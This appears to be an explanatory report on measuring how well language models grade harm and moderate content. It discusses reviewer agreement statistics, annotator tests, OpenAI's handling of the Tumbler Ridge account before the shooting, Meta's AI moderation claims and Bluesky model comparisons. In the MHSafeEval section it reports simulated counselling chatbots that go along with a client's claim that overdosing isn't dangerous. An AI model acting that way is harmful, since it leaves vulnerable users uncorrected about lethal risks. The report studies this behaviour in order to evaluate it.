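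The comparison is also uneven. The human figure compares one reviewer with the other, while the model's figure compares it with the consensus, which is an easier target. Say two reviewers agree on 60% of items, and their consensus sides with each of them equally often on the rest. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on 80% of items. A model that matches it on 65% has beaten the 60% baseline while doing worse than either reviewer. (The 80% is a little unfair in the other direction, because the reviewers wrote the consensus themselves.)

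The sample is also tiny. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, ten for each of the same 10 incidents. The AI Act level has only 10 ratings, so one changed answer shifts exact agreement by ten percentage points. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

To improve the AI Act scores, MIT had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. MIT tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers on all five classifications, but this test used the same 10 incidents.

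Trying six prompts and keeping the best would produce some improvement by luck alone. If every prompt had a true accuracy of 60%, each would have a 17% chance of getting at least eight of 10 incidents right. The chance that at least one of the six would do so could be as high as 67%, though it would be lower in practice because all six are tested on the same incidents. The clarifications also responded to known mistakes on those incidents, so they may do little more than correct these 10 cases. MIT plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents for checking. Until then, the pilot is decent evidence that the revised prompt fixed errors on its own test set, but weak evidence about how it will perform on new incidents.

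### What happens to the disputed cases

Agreement also depends on which cases the calculation includes. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade the harm done by chatbots acting as mental-health counsellors. To check its grades, two experts independently judged 100 simulated dialogues as harmful or not. The experts could also answer "neutral", and Lee and colleagues excluded dialogues with that answer from each comparison.

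| Comparison | Dialogues kept | Agreement as reported | Agreement if "neutral" counts as a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and expert A | 91 | 86.8% | 79% |
| Model and expert B | 90 | 80.0% | 72% |

The figures in the last column are too low, since the model had to choose a side and could never match a "neutral". But the reported figures are too high, because they leave out the dialogues an expert found hardest to call. Even without those dialogues, kappa was low, at 0.33 for expert A and 0.39 for expert B. A fairer test would let the model answer "neutral" too.

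Lee and colleagues report 77.9% agreement between the model and the experts' joint verdict on the 86 dialogues where each expert took a side. The published precision and recall imply that a dialogue counted as harmful only if both experts said so, and that the experts split on at least 17 of the 86. Counting splits as "not harmful" is strict and penalises the model for agreeing with the expert who saw harm. Dropping the splits instead would have raised agreement above 90%.

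Experts agreed least on dialogues in which the simulated counsellor passively went along with something harmful. In one example, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous, and the counsellor asks what makes them feel that way instead of correcting them. A desk that drops disputed posts from its tests could lose this kind of case, so it should publish how many it dropped and the score with them included.

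### Leaving one analyst out

The MIT comparison was uneven because the reviewers helped to write the reference. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this by removing one person at a time and asking who represents the others better, that person or the model. They recommend at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. With five analysts, the test works as follows:

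1. Set one analyst aside. For each post, calculate what share of the other four gave the same grade as the model, and what share gave the same grade as the absent analyst.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the analyst's, and give the analyst a point if the reverse holds. A tie gives both a point.
3. Average the points over all posts. This gives $\rho^f$ for the model and $\rho^h$ for the analyst.
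4. Use a paired t-test to see whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
5. Repeat for the other four analysts, and correct the results for having run five tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the analysts.

Suppose the model rates the road post urgent. If the absent analyst also rated it urgent, the remaining four are split two and two, so the model and the analyst tie. If the absent analyst rated it high, the model matches three of the remaining four and the analyst matches one, so the model scores higher.

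Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results varied a lot within a dataset. When the task was to rate emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine qualities. A desk should therefore test the parts of its policy separately where it can.

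This is a better test than a comparison with a two-person baseline, but it doesn't fully treat disagreement as information. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model scores best by always predicting the majority vote. A model that is properly unsure about the road post gets no credit for that uncertainty. They say that inherently subjective tasks call for other methods, and they propose a modification that gives minority opinions more weight.

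Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ when the annotators are experts, because experts are expensive. That lets a model pass even if it represents the group noticeably worse than an analyst does, and on the desk's normal stream it lets almost anything pass. If all five analysts correctly grade 100 posts from that stream, one of them urgent, a program that never flags anything ties with every analyst on 99 posts and loses on one. Its disadvantage is 0.01, far inside the allowance, so it passes. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment for unbalanced labels, and a desk would need either that or a test set with many more urgent and borderline posts.

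Some desks can't run the test because no group of analysts grades the same posts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) avoids this problem by repeatedly drawing a few human grades for each post, replacing one with the model's grade, and checking that agreement among the grades hasn't fallen by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in about half of the set-ups.

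### When more than one grade is defensible

Everything so far assumes that each analyst gives one grade. The two analysts who graded the road post "high" may have thought "urgent" was also reasonable or plainly wrong, and their recorded votes would be the same either way.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for every rating they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. If three of five analysts rate a post urgent and the other two choose a different rating, the response sets show whether those two would also accept urgent. The number of analysts who endorse urgent could therefore be anywhere from three to five. The desk then sets a threshold, such as escalating any post that at least half of the analysts would accept as urgent, and checks how often the model's answers lead to the same decision as the analysts' response sets. The threshold is a policy choice, and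 a desk that worries about missed posts can set it low.

An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how a recorded vote comes about:

$$\mathbf{O} = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{E}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}.$$

$\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they were careful, $\mathbf{E}$ adds their slips, and $\mathbf{F}$ describes how raters choose when they have to pick one option from their set. $\mathbf{O}$ is the resulting distribution of votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if nobody makes a slip, you can't recover $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ from the votes unless the options cover every response set. A form that offers only "high" and "urgent" fails this condition, and adding "either" would fix it.

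Analysts and models may also choose differently when they must give a single grade to a post that could fit two. An analyst in doubt might pick the higher grade to be safe, while a model following a rule like the one in OpenAI's sample spam policy would pick the lower. Their recorded grades would then differ even though both consider the same two grades acceptable.

In one example from the early version, people had rated online comments for toxicity. One of the answers was, in effect, "not toxic or hard to say", and nobody had asked the raters who chose it whether "toxic" would also have been reasonable. If none of them would have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same filtering decision as the raters on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% of them would have, the figures were 42% and 100%. The choice of model therefore depends on how many would have accepted it, which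 the dataset doesn't record.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. It found that the usual method, which forces each rater to give one answer, could select a model that performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. That is the worst case, so many desks would lose less. With response sets, though, an analyst who selects every option can never be wrong. The queue also still needs one grade, so it makes sense to collect the analyst's single choice as well.

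### Separating disagreement from error

Defenders of a single agreed grade reply that much of this disagreement is error. Analysts get tired, skim a post or forget a rule. If the desk scores a model against the raw spread of grades, it rewards the model for reproducing those mistakes.

Some disagreement between analysts comes from carelessness, and repeat labelling shows how much. The desk gives analysts some of the same posts again a few weeks later, mixed in with new ones and with the earlier grades hidden. When an analyst changes her answer, at least one of the two was unreliable. If two analysts each repeat their own answers and still differ, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason.

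The arithmetic is simple for two grades, if slips are random and equally common among analysts. Let $q$ be how often an analyst disagrees with her own earlier grade, and $b$ how often two analysts disagree with each other. The share of posts on which they have a stable difference is

$$s = \frac{b - q}{1 - 2q}.$$

If two analysts disagree on 30% of posts and each changes her own answer on 10% when she labels them again, then $s$ is 25%, meaning they see a quarter of the posts differently. If each changes her answer on 30%, $s$ is zero and the disagreement is all noise. Analysts who remember a post will look more consistent than they are, which makes $s$ too high.

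However, repeat labelling can't detect poor training, because an analyst who has misread the policy will make the same mistake twice. When two analysts consistently disagree, the desk has to ask both which rule they applied. If one of them changes her grade once someone explains the rule, the problem was training. Better training could remove a lot of disagreement, as detailed guidelines did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. A merged label shouldn't hide the disagreement that remains when both analysts know the policy and can defend their grades.

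How much rater error matters also depends on how the grades are used. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a 30% error rate among raters had less effect on which model came out best than forcing raters to choose one answer. But the errors clearly distorted estimates of how common harmful content was, which is the number on the desk's dashboard.

A single round of grades can't show why reviewers disagree. In the MIT pilot, each model classified every incident three times, but the two reviewers made only one independent pass before they discussed their answers. Their kappa of 0.31 on severity could reflect real differences about what counts as serious harm, or it could mean that each reviewer would have graded some incidents differently a week later.

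## The case for judging assessments by what happened

If the two reviewers in the MIT pilot had graded every incident identically on two occasions, that would show they were consistent, but not that the incidents they called severe were the ones that hurt people. Some people therefore want to judge a grade by what happened afterwards. They argue that triage exists to prevent harm, so a grade is right if it picks out a case that leads to harm, even if every analyst disagreed with it.

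Judging assessments by what happened has a big advantage for testing models, because either the model or the analysts can turn out to be more accurate. When the analysts' grades are the reference, a model can match the analysts but never beat them. Suppose five analysts grade a post low, a model grades it urgent, and by the next morning somebody has drowned because of it. Scored against the analysts, the model made the worst over-triage error on the scale, even though the outcome supports its grade.

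Analysts act on urgent posts and sometimes prevent the harm, so the standard should be whether a case would lead to harm if nobody intervened. Once an analyst intervenes, nobody can observe that outcome directly.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account several times for "furtherance of violent activities", according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers by Owen and Hayes (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

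The company's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it said the account did not appear to meet that threshold. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company said it kept the threshold high because unannounced police visits to someone's home can cause distress and referrals raise privacy concerns.

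On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old who had held the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and an educational assistant.

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago". Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

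On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't publish how many referrals led to arrests or how many users they involved. OpenAI also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

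Much about the case is still in dispute. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026, alleging that the company chose not to warn the police. No court has tested the claims or applied a duty to warn to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. OpenAI has also asked a US court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a US judge has ordered the chat logs unsealed on 8 December. Most of the public argument about the June decision has therefore come from people who haven't seen what the reviewers saw.

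The case strongly supports judging assessments by outcomes. A model that recommended calling the police in June 2025 over-triaged the account if the reference label is the company's final decision, but if the reference is the outcome, the model was right and the company's decision was wrong.

### How much one outcome can prove

Whether the decision was unreasonable depends on what OpenAI's reviewers knew. Much of what makes the case look obvious now came from elsewhere, and the reviewers probably had none of it. CityNews lists a Roblox account that the game's developers had banned, posts about psychotic breaks, and comments on a website about gore and death. The police knew about her mental-health problems, and had removed guns from her home and later returned them.

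Even a well-judged set of decisions will include some disasters. Suppose reviewers dismiss 1,000 accounts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an attack, and suppose they have estimated that risk exactly right. The chance of at least one attack is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The public would then hear about the one account and not about the other 999.

The outcome is some evidence of who judged the risk better. If one reviewer had put the risk at one in a thousand and another at one in ten, the attack would support the second reviewer's estimate. But a reviewer who says one in ten about every account would look just as accurate after an attack. To know whether the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police had better judgement or just a lower threshold for referral, you would need to know how many other accounts they wanted to refer and what became of those people.

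It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved, and a grade can be wrong even if a better one would not have saved anyone. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that the attack "could have been prevented", according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. He may be right, but a referral would have gone to police who already knew about the shooter. *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (Jones and Acharya, 2026) cites crime experts who think the police or other authorities may also have missed chances to intervene.

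Attacks are too rare for us to fix these problems by collecting more outcomes. If three occur in a year and the model flagged two of the attackers, its measured sensitivity is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 99%. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points takes around 60 attacks. At three a year, that would take 20 years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then.

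### When a warning prevents the harm

Some harms are common enough to count, such as injuries during a long flood, but the desk's own work distorts the count. Suppose that all 100 of the day's truly urgent posts would lead to harm if nobody acted, and that acting on a flagged post prevents the harm three times out of four. The model flags 80 of them, so the desk prevents 60 harms and 20 happen anyway. The 20 posts the model missed lead to another 20 harms. The model had flagged the posts behind half of these 40 harms, so its measured sensitivity is 50%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

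In general, if $s$ is the true sensitivity and $e$ is the share of harms that acting on a flag prevents,

$$s_{\text{measured}} = \frac{s(1-e)}{s(1-e) + (1-s)}.$$

The model's measured sensitivity falls as the desk gets better at preventing harm from flagged posts. If the desk prevents all of that harm, measured sensitivity is zero, the same as for the program that never flags anything, even though 20 people a day come to harm with the model and 100 with the program.

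Precision suffers in the same way, because each harm the desk prevents looks like a false alarm. In October, OpenAI linked to two news reports in support of its referrals, one of which concerns a farmer in Brazil. According to Rijo, investigators accused the man of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information on, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators got only the farmer's side of the conversation. The son is alive, as you would expect whether the referral saved him or his father was never going to kill him.

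An arrest doesn't settle the question either, since it happened because of the referral. If OpenAI counted arrests as proof that its referrals were right, its own warnings would help to produce the evidence for them. It would be better to look at what the police found when they arrived, such as a weapon or a written plan, because a real plotter would have had those before anyone stepped in. (The case also can't be one of the 200. The man left custody on 13 August, so the arrest was around 20 June, before the third quarter began.)

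Many harms also leave no record. Someone who drinks unsafe water after reading the tap water post may be ill for two days without telling anyone why. This wouldn't matter much if records went missing at random, but a desk follows up the posts it flagged and rarely hears about the rest. Suppose nobody prevents any harm, and the desk learns of 90% of the harms from flagged posts but only 30% of those from missed ones. It records 72 of the 80 harms from flagged posts and 6 of the 20 from missed ones, so measured sensitivity is 92% instead of 80%. Patchy records can therefore make a model look better than it is, while successful interventions make it look worse. A desk usually has both problems and can't assume that they cancel out.

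### Why most referrals would be false

The desk's prevalence of 1% is far too high for mass violence. In an example with a much lower prevalence, a chatbot company has 100 million users, 100 of whom will carry out a serious attack this year unless someone stops them. Its detector flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. Human reviewers then refer 90% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the other flagged users. All of these numbers are invented, and the error rates are optimistically low.

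| Stage | Would attack | Would not attack | Share who would attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After automated detection | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 81 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |

The odds that a referred person would attack are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of each stage:

$$\frac{100}{99{,}999{,}900} \times \frac{0.9}{0.001} \times \frac{0.9}{0.01} \approx 0.081,$$

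which is a probability of about 7.5%. The company has narrowed the search from one in a million to one in 13, which is impressive, and 12 of every 13 people it reports to the police still wouldn't have attacked anyone. For half of the referrals to be right, the reviewers would have to wrongly pass on fewer than one in 1,200 of the harmless users they see, instead of one in 100.

Alarming conversations are also common. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have chats with signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. For a company with 100 million weekly users, that would be 150,000 people. Suicide risk is a different danger, but the figure gives an idea of how much worrying talk a detector has to sort through.

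Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects stricter reporting to wrongly flag more people. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automated reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath.

A referral that is false in this sense can still be sensible. If a police visit prevents half of the attacks it comes in time for, each referral has about a 3.7% chance of preventing an attack. Referring all 1,081 people is then worth it if an attack is more than about 27 times as bad as a needless police visit, and most people would say a mass shooting is much worse than that. Anyone who scored each referral by its own outcome would mark 1,000 of them as mistakes.

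The argument gets weaker as the criteria get looser. Suppose the company relaxes its threshold so that reviewers refer 95% of the real attackers they see instead of 90%, and 3% of the others instead of 1%. That adds four or five attackers and about 2,000 people who would have hurt nobody, so only about one in 450 of the extra referrals is correct. To justify the extra referrals, an attack would have to be about 900 times as bad as a needless visit. That may still be acceptable, but it's a much harder decision than the average over all referrals suggests. OpenAI's more flexible criteria involve the same kind of trade, and the total of 200 referrals doesn't show how good the trade was, because it could be the same whether half of those people were dangerous or only two were.

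### What outcomes are good for

Outcomes are most useful for investigating known failures. You can't estimate an error rate from a single failure, but one is enough to show that a safeguard has a flaw. After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed.

Everyone now knows how the case ended, which makes it harder to review whether the June assessment was a mistake. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today has this problem. A fairer test would hide the outcome. OpenAI could take the file as it stood in June 2025, remove the identifying details, and mix it with 50 other files that its systems flagged that month. Reviewers who don't recognise the case would then grade all 51 under the new criteria. If they refer this file and three others, the new criteria are better at identifying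 danger, but if they refer 40 others with it, OpenAI has mostly just lowered its threshold for referral.

Outcomes can also help to check groups of cases. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the police. Reviewing old cases like this is good practice after any change of criteria. O'Leary dates the looser criteria to several months before her letter, which puts them before the attack. If the June account does meet those criteria, reviewing old cases when they changed could have led OpenAI to refer it to the police in time.

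A group check can also reduce the distortion from interventions by comparing only cases that got the same response. Suppose a company banned 2,000 accounts without referring them, and its model had graded half of them high and half medium. If police anywhere charged 30 people from the high group and 10 from the medium group with a violent offence within a year, the gap would be decent evidence that the grades track danger, because neither group had a police visit that might have prevented a crime or drawn extra attention. If police charged 20 people from each group, the company would have little reason to trust the distinction. Charges for violence are much more common than mass shootings, so there are enough of them to compare, but they are only a stand-in for the harm that matters most.

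Judging assessments by what happened is difficult because a company doesn't normally learn who is later charged, and finding out means matching its users against police records, which itself intrudes on their privacy. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't said which figures it will include. To judge its referrals, outsiders would need to know how many flagged cases reviewers dismissed, what the police found when they followed up the rest, and how many of the people in the dismissed cases later hurt someone.

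## Do models match trained moderators?

Platforms seldom learn what happened after they removed a post or left it up, so published comparisons mostly score a model against moderators' decisions. Meta's claim that its language models now make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers is the boldest and the hardest to check.

### Meta's claim

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently did better than its current methods. It would also rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta reported that in early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%.

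Language models had quickly taken over about half of Meta's human review requests by June, when the Financial Times reported that the company wanted to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder dates the takeover of that first half to 2025, but two other summaries of the same article, Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* and 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), date it to 2026, which fits the March announcement better.

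The June article also reported Meta's main figures, that its language models on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more actual violations. Економічна правда describes these as results of preliminary tests since March. In November, Meta gave the Guardian the same two figures and attributed them to "the latest tests", in a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Either newer tests produced the same averages, or the figures were at least five months old.

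Meta made a narrower claim earlier, in 2025, when it said language models were beginning to beat human performance "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*.

Some Meta employees describe much worse performance. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports a further complaint, which Meta rejects, that the company doesn't have good enough metrics to judge the models' performance. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems misread context, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to reach a person who can reverse a mistake.

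The available outside data can't settle the dispute. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae points out that these cases don't show that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. The count may also have risen because more people had heard of the group and reported to it.

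### What the percentages leave open

The first missing detail is what counts as a mistake. Suppose that human reviewers, rather than a model, worked at the invented monitoring desk, and that they caught 80 urgent posts, missed 20 and raised 200 false alarms. An AI that finds 10% more urgent posts would catch 88, but the number of false alarms it raises depends on which mistakes fell by 13%.

| What counts as a mistake | Reviewers | AI, 13% lower | False alarms from the AI |
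| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A false alarm | 200 | 174 | 174 |
| Any error, including a miss | 220 | about 191 | about 179 |
| The share of flags that are wrong | 71% | 62% | about 144 |

All three readings are improvements, so this ambiguity matters less than the missing baseline. Without a baseline, "10% more violations" could mean that sensitivity rose from 80% to 88% or from 40% to 44%.

It is also unclear who set the reference label. Meta comes closest to identifying them in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which says the company compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. That would be a sensible design, because either the model or an ordinary reviewer could score higher when both are judged against senior staff. But the page doesn't report the 13% figure, the number of senior reviewers, how often they disagree, or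 whether they grade without seeing the model's answer.

The results also depend on which posts the senior reviewers check. Sending them only the posts on which the model and the ordinary reviewers disagree would save work, but it would hide the violations that both miss. Suppose the ordinary reviewers miss 20 violations and the model misses 15, including 10 that both miss. The senior reviewers never see those 10, so they count 10 misses for the ordinary reviewers and five for the model. The model appears to miss 50% fewer violations than the ordinary reviewers, but it actually misses 25% fewer. Meta hasn't said that it tests this way, but readers can't rule it out.

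Employees' complaints make language the most pressing gap. Meta says the new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages, but this doesn't show how accurate they are in each language. Meta and its critics could both be right if the AI makes fewer mistakes overall but more in less widely used languages. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 in widely used languages and 200 in all others. If the AI makes 600 and 270 respectively, its total is 870, exactly 13% fewer, but speakers of the less widely used languages face 35% more mistakes.

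Averaging over severity can mislead in the same way. If reviewers find 900 spam posts and 100 threats, and a model finds 1,040 spam posts and 60 threats, the model has found 10% more violations. Most people would still prefer the reviewers, because they found 40 more threats.

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the plan's potential to protect speech and spare reviewers from odious content. They also urged Meta to publish its test results so that people could see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The 13% figure may well be true on average, but without those results it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model can triage threats in a particular language.

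### What a model learns from past decisions

According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. This training gives the models an advantage over any single reviewer, but also a weakness that an ordinary test would miss.

Suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of posts, 6% because they all misread a rule in the same way and 4% because an individual reviewer makes a mistake. A model trained on thousands of their decisions can learn what reviewers usually do without learning the individual mistakes, so it would be wrong on only 6% of posts. That is 40% fewer errors than the reviewers make, which makes Meta's smaller figure of 13% quite believable.

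The model has also learned the misreading. If the senior reviewers who write the test labels share it, they will mark the model as perfect and the ordinary reviewers as wrong 4% of the time. Nobody in the company can see the remaining mistakes. These mistakes would also be more uniform than before, because at least a few human reviewers might have read the rule correctly.

Appeals are probably better training data than first decisions, since somebody has looked at the post twice. But people mostly appeal when they have lost a post or an account. A model that learned only from appeals would see many posts that Meta removed and few harmful ones that it wrongly left up, which for triage are the costlier errors. (The company has also told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, so it isn't clear which model earned the 13%.)

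### Ten comments that people dispute

Researchers outside the platforms have published much more detail, but on far fewer posts. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares how a platform's AI, its professional moderators and its users judged the same 10 comments from AOL. The comments include two examples each of violence, hate speech, sexual explicitness, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing someone's private information).

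OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, supplied the data. Its AI either publishes a comment and sends it to a moderator for verification, or holds it until a person approves it. One paid moderator then makes the final decision. The AI and the moderators agreed on six comments:

| | Moderator removed it | Moderator approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI held it | 2 | 1 |
| AI published it | 3 | 4 |

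Two raters with these rates of holding and removing would agree on half the comments by chance, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. With the moderators as the reference, the AI's sensitivity is two out of five, or 40%. With a sample this small, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

It would also be unfair to count the three published comments as misses, because OpenWeb's AI had no information about a final verdict and its "publish" setting sends every comment on to a person. The result is more relevant to a platform that wants to drop human review, since those three comments would then have stayed up. The moderators may also not have been blind to the AI's assessment, because each comment reached them through the workflow the AI had assigned it to.

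OpenWeb also asked 863 registered users whether to leave each of the 10 comments up. They saw only the comment's text, without the thread or headline, and chose to leave it up 66% of the time. The AI published seven of the comments and the moderators approved five. Users agreed with the AI on 65% of decisions (a kappa of 0.189) and with the moderators on 54% (a kappa of 0.086).

Barnoy rightly warns against reading this as evidence that the AI is more accurate. The finding also depends on very few comments, because users can be closer to one side only where the AI and the moderators disagree, which happened four times. Over half of the AI's overall lead comes from a single doxxing comment that the AI published and a moderator removed, and that 78% of users would have left up. The lead's narrow confidence interval accounts for uncertainty about which users answered, but not about which comments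 OpenWeb picked.

The users' reasons are more informative than their votes. When they chose to leave a comment up, they said it wasn't toxic 38% of the time, and that it was toxic but not enough to remove 35% of the time. Users in the second group may have agreed with the moderator about what was wrong with the comment and disagreed about what to do. A yes-or-no test records that as disagreement, but a severity scale would show that they were one step apart.

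### Clear cases on Bluesky

The strongest evidence that models can match moderators comes from Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*. They tested seven models on 3,306 English posts from the social network Bluesky, which publishes its moderators' labels. Four models were proprietary, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other three were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each model received a one-sentence definition of rudeness, intolerance or threats, and answered yes or no to whether a post fit it.

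The rudeness test used 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label. Two of the paper's authors also labelled all 1,306. The models agreed with Bluesky's label on 84% to 91% of the posts, while pairs of human raters agreed with each other on 83% to 92%. By that measure, the models were as good as another person. The small open-weight models did about as well as the large ones, which helps a desk that can't send private messages to an outside company.

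Chou and colleagues report separate results for posts on which all the human raters agreed. On rudeness, the models' sensitivity was 95% to 98% and their specificity was 91% to 96%. (The paper's abstract gives specificity as the higher of the two, but the detailed results show the reverse.) On intolerance and threats, specificity was 98% to 100%, but sensitivity was much lower for every model except GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, and fell as low as 72%. This is the opposite of what triage needs, because the models flagged rudeness slightly too often, though it can usually wait, and most of them missed more of the serious content.

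Several details make "as good as a moderator" too generous:

- Two of the three human raters were researchers, not trained moderators. The methods describe their labels for the rudeness posts only, although the introduction says they labelled every post.
- Nobody has confirmed that people wrote Bluesky's labels. The researchers infer it from the fact that more than 80% of them appeared at least a day after the post, but an automated system that waits for user reports could be just as slow.
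- Posts on which every human agrees are the easy ones. The road post from the flood, which split the desk's analysts three to two, would not be in this part of the test.
- The content filters of Microsoft and Google blocked some posts before the models could answer, and the researchers counted each block as a "yes".

The filters probably affect the scores a lot. On the rudeness test, Microsoft's filter blocked 136 posts sent to GPT-5, about 10% of the total. If nearly all of those carried Bluesky's label, the filter supplied at least about a quarter of GPT-5's correct "yes" answers. On the threats test, it blocked 255 posts. GPT-5's scores therefore measure the model and the filter together, and a team that turned the filter off could get different results.

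When a model ran past its 10,000-token limit without answering, the researchers dropped the post from that model's score. This happened on 60 posts for gpt-oss-20b, 43 of them in the rudeness test. A moderation team can't drop posts from a live queue, so it needs a rule for these cases, such as sending them all to a person.

The test's mix of posts also makes the models look better than they would in practice. About 40% of the posts in the rudeness test carried the "rude" label, but only 26 posts in a sample of 4.3 million from Bluesky did. A model with 94% specificity would wrongly flag roughly a quarter of a million posts in that sample. Moderators presumably see only a fraction of Bluesky's posts, so many more than 26 were rude, but the queue would be too long to manage at any plausible rate of rudeness.

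### Equal scores, different decisions

Models with similar scores can still make different decisions on the same post. If one model agrees with Bluesky's label on 91% of posts and another on 84%, the two disagree with each other on between 7% and 25% of posts. The exact figure depends on how much their mistakes overlap, which a table of accuracies doesn't show.

Two models with the same sensitivity can miss different posts. If each catches 80 of 100 urgent posts and they have no misses in common, the choice between them affects whether 40 of those posts are caught. It makes no difference if they miss the same 20. A platform that compares only the models' sensitivity can't tell which is the case.

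In the Bluesky study, no model was the most accurate on all three tests, so the ranking changed with the type of harm. Microsoft's filter was also inconsistent. On the same set of posts about threats, it blocked 324 sent to GPT-4o, 279 sent to Grok 4 and 255 sent to GPT-5, so it blocked at least 69 posts for GPT-4o that it let through to GPT-5. Different filter settings for each model may explain this.

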